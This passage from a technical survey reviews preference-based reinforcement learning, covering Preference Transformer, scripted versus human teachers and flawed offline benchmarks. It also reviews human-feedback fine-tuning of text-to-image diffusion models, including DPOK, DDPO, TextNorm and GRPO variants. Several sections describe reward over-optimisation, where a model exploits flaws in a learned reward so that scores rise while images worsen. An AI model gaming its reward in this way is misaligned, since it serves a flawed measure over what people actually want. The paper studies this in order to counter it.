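| Manipulation | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

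The AntMaze result is strong, since Preference Transformer beat the standard model on all four datasets with human answers. The locomotion advantage is less secure because about 86% of it comes from a single dataset for the one-legged Hopper, on which the standard model scored 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. The gap on manipulation is under two points.

The LSTM's modest AntMaze score with human answers suggests that memory of earlier steps isn't enough alone. But Kim and colleagues didn't test their transformer without the importance weights, so the improvement could come from the weights or the better network. Memory clearly mattered in another experiment, where they taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 human answers. The reward has to depend on the number of rotations completed, and an agent with the standard reward model failed to learn the trick.

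### Where people and scripts disagree

The ranking of the methods depended on the teacher. On the locomotion tasks, the LSTM came first with scripted answers, while Preference Transformer came first with human ones. The standard model's score fell 17 points when human answers replaced scripted ones. A researcher using only scripted teachers would have seen almost no reason to prefer Preference Transformer to the standard model on these tasks.

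Kim and colleagues compared the two sets of answers and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one AntMaze pair, the script selected the robot closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, while the human teacher chose the one still on its feet. In a similar pair, the script didn't account for a fall by Walker. The human teachers were following written instructions to mark down robots that fell or wandered off, and the task's reward formula doesn't fully capture these failures.

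This is a more serious problem for B-Pref than an unrealistic error rate. Its settings can make a simulated teacher careless or short-sighted, but they can't make the teacher's preferences depend on anything missing from the true reward. Kim and colleagues concluded that scripted benchmarks such as B-Pref might not be enough and called for a new one. Lee and Abbeel co-wrote both that paper and the B-Pref paper.

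The human evidence also has a weakness, because the authors both gave the answers used in training and judged the finished agents, preferring those trained with Preference Transformer. They hid which method had produced each clip, but they still shared an idea of good behaviour that outsiders might not share. They left crowdsourcing to future work, and crowd workers have since labelled more than 15 million steps of behaviour across 30 common tasks. Agents trained on those labels performed competitively with agents trained on hand-designed rewards, so expert teachers may be less essential than Kim and colleagues supposed.

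W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, who had already found disagreement between people and scripts in simple grid worlds, proposed a different explanation in 2022. In their model, people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

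where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can still collect from state $s$. Suppose every step costs 1 until a robot reaches its goal. One robot starts ten steps away and walks three steps straight towards the goal. Another starts three steps away and walks three steps in the wrong direction. Both clips total −3, so the standard model rates them as equal. The first robot's regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0, and the second's is −3 − (−3 − 6) = 6. Most people would probably prefer the first.

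Importance weights can't express this directly, because regret depends on what the robot could have done instead. Regret is hard to use because $V^*$ depends on the reward the model is still learning. Kim and colleagues noted that the grid-world method relied on several assumptions and suggested combining the two approaches. Joey Hejna and colleagues later built a regret-based model into *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which trains the agent's policy directly on the comparisons.

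Hejna had also worked with Dorsa Sadigh on a simpler alternative that does without a separate reward model. Their 2023 paper, *Inverse Preference Learning*, reported that a smaller network trained on the same kind of data achieved results competitive with transformer-based reward models.

### When almost any reward will do

An agent can score well in offline RL even when its reward is wrong, because offline algorithms discourage actions that the dataset doesn't cover, which can keep the agent close to good recorded behaviour. Daniel Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a trivial reward produced good policies on many offline tasks, which makes those tasks unsuitable for testing learned rewards. Anqi Li and colleagues reported the same year that even wrong rewards could produce good policies, and called the effect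 a "survival instinct". In 2024, Heewoong Choi and colleagues created a new dataset to avoid this problem when they tested LiRE, which learns rewards from ranked lists of clips.

Preference Transformer's AntMaze and locomotion datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline collection affected by this criticism. On one of the Walker datasets, all three reward models scored between 108 and 111 with human answers, and the true reward scored 108. Scores on that dataset can't be used to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one, but scores on AntMaze can. On one of the AntMaze datasets, the standard model scored 19, the LSTM 20 and Preference Transformer 65, with the same human answers and the same RL algorithm. The objection therefore weakens the paper's strongest result less than it weakens the locomotion average. Kim and colleagues didn't train an agent on a constant reward, which would have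 been a useful check.

Yang, Hu and colleagues did run that check in *OPRIDE*, on robot-arm datasets they had deliberately made difficult. They also used Preference Transformer as a baseline, with ten queries per task. Four tasks appear in both comparisons.

| Task | Zero reward | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push Wall | 81.9 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
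| Sweep | 29.0 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |

On three of the four, a reward of zero at every step produced a better agent than Preference Transformer did. With so few answers, a learned reward can steer an agent away from good behaviour it would otherwise have copied. Kim and colleagues had tested their model with 100 to 1,000 queries, far more than the ten used here. Across ten arm tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues reported averages of 31.4 for Preference Transformer and 65.3 for OPRIDE. The gap was much smaller on AntMaze, where the scores were 50.4 and 56.8. OPRIDE uses the same transformer architecture, so its advantage comes from choosing better queries and from giving less weight to distant rewards where its estimates are uncertain.

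Later work has also reused the human answers from the original experiments. Gao and Fang (2024) credit Preference Transformer for the locomotion datasets in *WiseRL*, their library of offline preference-based methods. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) avoided D4RL because of the survival instinct, but took human-labelled data from Preference Transformer for a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. Its method learns how the environment behaves before it is given any preferences, and has no separate reward model. On two versions of the pen task it scored 70.2 and 89.0, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO, an earlier method that also has no separate reward model. To test the effect of noise, Yang, Hsu and colleagues flipped answers at random, as B-Pref does, and their method still beat its rivals on the four-legged robot with 20% of the answers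 reversed.

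## Human feedback for text-to-image models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, often about 50. At each step, a neural network guided by the written prompt predicts a slightly cleaner version. By early 2023, models such as Stable Diffusion could produce attractive pictures, but they often drew the wrong number of objects or gave them the wrong colours. Lee and his co-authors at Google and Berkeley tried to correct these errors with human feedback, which others had already used to improve language models.

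### Good and bad labels

For their February 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate 27,528 images from 2,774 prompts, which combined everyday objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds, as in "Two green dogs on the table". Two people labelled the images good or bad according to whether they matched the prompt, and skipped the 5% that were hard to judge. They rated 70% of the colour images good but only 34% of the counting images. Lee and colleagues collected far more labels than the 1,400 queries PEBBLE used for walking, and they didn't use PEBBLE's methods for picking informative queries.

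The reward model builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts the image $x$ and the prompt $z$ into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a small network turns these into a reward $r(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. Training brings this reward close to the human label $y$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - r(x,z))^2\right]$$

A second loss gets more out of each good label. If a person has approved a picture of a red dog, "green dog" and "blue dog" must be wrong descriptions of it. The program generates such alternatives and trains the reward model to pick out the original prompt, number $i$ in the list:

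$$L_{\text{pc}} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,z_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,z_j)/T}}, \qquad L_{\text{reward}} = L_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda L_{\text{pc}}$$

Lee and colleagues set $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the picture scores 0.9 with "red dog" and 0.6 with each of the two wrong prompts, the formula gives the right prompt a probability of 37%. If the wrong prompts' scores fall to 0.1, the probability rises to 43% and the loss drops from 1.00 to 0.85. Like cropping in SURF, adding wrong prompts creates extra training examples without extra human work. It made the reward model more accurate. On new prompts, the model's scores matched human preferences about 80% of the time, more often than CLIP's matching score did.

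The last stage fine-tunes the image model:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[-r(x,z)\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce generated images, weighting each by its reward, so an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Since no reward is negative, the loss never pushes the model away from a bad image. The second term continues ordinary training on 625,000 captioned web images, which helps the model keep its general ability. The method is supervised learning on a fixed set of images and involves no RL.

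### Better matches, worse pictures

Lee and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real photographs. Lower is better.

| Model | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With 16,000 unlabelled generated images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With web images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

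The extra data recovered most of the lost quality. The rewards in the table come from the same reward model that guided the training, so they probably overstate the result.

The human evaluation is a fairer test. For each of 120 prompts, nine raters compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original, without knowing which was which. Half the prompts featured objects missing from the labelled images, such as tigers. In about 50% of the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. On image fidelity, at least seven raters preferred the original in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Individual votes were more favourable to the fine-tuned model, which won more fidelity votes than it lost in every category of prompts with objects that appeared in the labelled images. Still, some of its pictures had garish colours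 or duplicated objects. Lee and colleagues suggested that this was partly because they had mainly asked the labellers how well images matched the prompt.

They also tried using the reward model to select images, without any fine-tuning. The original model made 16 images per prompt, and the program kept the four with the highest rewards. Compared with four random images, these won a seven-vote majority for matching the prompt 46% of the time, with no loss of fidelity. Compared directly with this method, the fine-tuned model won more majorities for matching the prompt (20% to 10%) but fewer for fidelity (3% to 20%). A good reward model alone thus provided most of the benefit, but this method required generating four times as many images for every request.

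### DPOK: denoising as a series of actions

Fine-tuning on a fixed collection limits the model to imitating the best pictures that the original model already made. Lee and colleagues expected RL to do better, since it would generate new images during training, but they put it off because RL needs a lot of tuning. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) took up the RL approach in May. Ying Fan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Kimin Lee made equal technical contributions.

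DPOK treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt together with the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner one. The reward is zero until the end, when a reward model scores the finished picture. Each step includes some fresh randomness, so the program can calculate how probable the chosen action was. Write $x_T$ for the starting noise, $x_0$ for the finished image and $R$ for its reward, $r(x_0,z)$. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change the network to increase the average reward, is then

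$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\right], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, z)$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction that makes one denoising step more probable, so if a picture receives a high reward, the update makes every step that led to it more likely. Suppose the original model draws four wolves correctly once in 20 attempts. As training proceeds, later batches contain more correct pictures, and the reward model also scores pictures that the original model would never have produced.

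This freedom makes it easier to exploit errors in the reward model, so Fan and colleagues added KL regularisation and maximised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,z)] - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,z)\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model. Ideally the penalty would compare the two models' finished images, but the probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate because many different paths lead to it. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum over steps is never smaller than the ideal penalty, so keeping the sum low keeps the ideal penalty low too. Each term is easy to compute. Both models' steps follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma_t$, so the KL term is the squared distance between their averages divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

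They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", and trained a separate model for each. Both methods used 20,000 generated images per prompt and a KL penalty. DPOK earned higher rewards on all four, and eight human raters preferred its pictures overall for both prompt matching and quality. Without the penalty, DPOK's pictures of the rabbit had unnatural shapes and oversaturated colours. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty made the pictures look better but generally lowered the reward.

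A model trained for one prompt has little practical use, so the tests on larger sets of prompts matter more. With 104 prompts from the MS-CoCo dataset, the average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with 183 from DrawBench it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. Scores from an automatic measure of visual appeal stayed level. Fan and colleagues measured the gains with the same prompts and reward used in training, and didn't report a supervised comparison for these sets. Training on many prompts also required more images and a second network to predict the reward, so that an image counted as good only if its reward exceeded the prediction.

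### Who came first

DPOK took its reward model from *ImageReward* (April 2023), by Jiazheng Xu and colleagues, who trained it on 136,892 comparisons of images generated from 8,878 prompts written by real users. These prompts covered a far wider range of requests than the colours and counts in Lee's February dataset. Fan and colleagues chose the model because it agreed with human judgements better than CLIP did, but on complex prompts it predicted the human choice only 65% of the time.

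*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Kevin Black and colleagues, came out in the same month as DPOK. Its method, DDPO, also treats denoising steps as actions. DDPO has two versions: one uses each batch of images for a single update, and the other reuses a batch for several updates and limits the size of each. Fan and colleagues described the two projects as concurrent and independent, and said the main difference was DPOK's analysis of KL regularisation. Fan and Kangwook Lee (a different researcher from Kimin Lee) had already applied policy gradients to diffusion models earlier in 2023, on small images, and DPOK's gradient formula adapts a theorem from that work.

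Later papers sometimes misstate this history. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits DDPO, DPOK and the February paper with first describing denoising as a decision process, although the February paper does not describe it that way.

Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, adapts DPO from language models and uses neither a reward model nor RL. It trains directly on pairs of images, teaching the model to denoise the preferred image better and the rejected one worse, relative to the original model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this is appealing because RL is unstable, needs fresh images for every update and can exploit flaws in the reward model. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes D3PO, also published in 2024, as a variant of Diffusion-DPO that differs mainly in how it samples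 the noisy images. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) continues this line of work.

### When the reward model is wrong

After moving to KAIST, Lee returned to the weakness of the reward model as last author of *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the images get worse. The team collected 27,500 new images for 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The team then tested how well existing reward models separated good images from bad ones.

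Their remedy, TextNorm, also scores the image against similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" for a request for two:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{e^{r(x,z_0)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,z_0)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(x,z_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_0$ is the real prompt and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between rewards affect the score. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a single wrong prompt, an image that scores 0.80 with the right prompt and 0.79 with the wrong one gets a normalised score of 0.52. Another that scores 0.70 and 0.40 gets 0.95. The raw reward favours the first image, but only the second clearly shows two dogs. This is the prompt-classification formula from February 2023, used here for scoring instead of training.

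The table shows the probability that each model scores a good image above a bad one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. PickScore is another reward model trained on human comparisons.

| Prompts | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counting | 0.595 | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

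TextNorm in the table combines ImageReward and PickScore, and combining them matters more than the new formula. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone reached 0.764. Normalising it raised the figure to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. For the varied and counting prompts, the combination subtracts a penalty when the two models disagree, to protect the image model from doubtful rewards. RUNE instead adds a bonus for disagreement to encourage a robot to explore.

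In supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as many human comparisons on prompt matching as it lost, with similar image quality. With RL, the gain in matching was larger, but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspected that their annotators' focus on matching had shaped the reward, much as the labellers' instructions had in the February paper. Better calibration had made the reward more accurate, but it still did not cover everything people want from a picture.

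### Speech, and the methods of 2025 and 2026

Fan and colleagues released DPOK's code in Google Research's public repository, but DDPO became the more common starting point. Even Kim and colleagues ran their RL experiments with DDPO, using a standard open-source library. Like PEBBLE, *HERO* (2024) aims to learn from little human feedback, but it works with image models. It also presents DDPO as its RL background.

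The most direct outside test of Lee's two methods comes from speech synthesis. In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned WaveGrad 2, a text-to-speech diffusion model, using an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings as the reward. Neither reward weighting, taken from the February paper, nor DDPO improved the speech, and both let the model drift too far from the original. DPOK did improve it, which supports Fan and colleagues' emphasis on the KL penalty. The team's own method, which penalises the model for getting worse at its original denoising task, did best. This penalty resembles the pre-training term in the February paper, but Chen and colleagues credit the idea to work on language models.

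Newer image generators often use flow matching, which turns noise into a picture along a predictable path. That leaves RL nothing to explore after the initial noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added randomness to each step without changing the overall distribution of images. They then applied GRPO, a method from language models that generates a group of outputs for each prompt and judges each against the group:

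$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training favours the third image and discourages the first. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions.

Liu and colleagues cite both of Lee's papers but take the description of denoising as a decision process from DDPO. They also tested a form of reward weighting from other papers and found that it did not improve as training went on. Their experiments give strong evidence for using a KL penalty. The model reached 95% with or without the penalty, but one automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on human preferences without the penalty, different starting noise produced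 nearly identical pictures. DPOK had used the same penalty for the same reason, but both papers took it from work on language models.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, applied GRPO to images and video. They write that the earlier methods DPOK and DDPO become unstable when trained on more than about 100 prompts. This slightly understates DPOK, which had improved its scores on 183 prompts, though DanceGRPO trained on more than 10,000. Their main numerical comparison is with DDPO, which raised a human-preference score from 0.239 to 0.297, while DanceGRPO raised it to 0.365.

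Xue and colleagues found that the KL penalty made little difference and left it out by default. But when they trained the FLUX model on the preference score alone, its GenEval result fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP's matching score as a second reward raised it to 0.687. Training for images that people prefer could therefore still make them less accurate under the new algorithm, and adding a second reward was one way to manage this tradeoff.

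*PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) changes how policy gradients distribute credit among denoising steps. The mathematics of the sampler gives some steps far more weight than others, regardless of their importance. PCPO evens out the weights, and reached the same rewards as DDPO and DanceGRPO 25% to 41% faster. Lee and Ye cite DPOK for limiting the size of updates and as an early, unstable approach, but they build on DDPO and DanceGRPO. Jeongjae Lee is a master's student of Jong Chul Ye at KAIST, so the paper comes from Kimin Lee's university but not his group.

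*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in research around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, with extensions to video, speech and 3D objects. *OP-GRPO* (2026) adapts Flow-GRPO to learn from images made by earlier versions of the model. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, but off-policy learning is much older than PEBBLE, so this similarity alone is not evidence of influence.

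It is unclear whether any deployed image generator documents using reward weighting or DPOK. ByteDance employees co-wrote DanceGRPO, and Kuaishou employees co-wrote Flow-GRPO. Both companies develop generative models, so this shows commercial interest in RL for image models, but the experiments used publicly available models and are not evidence of how either company trains its products.
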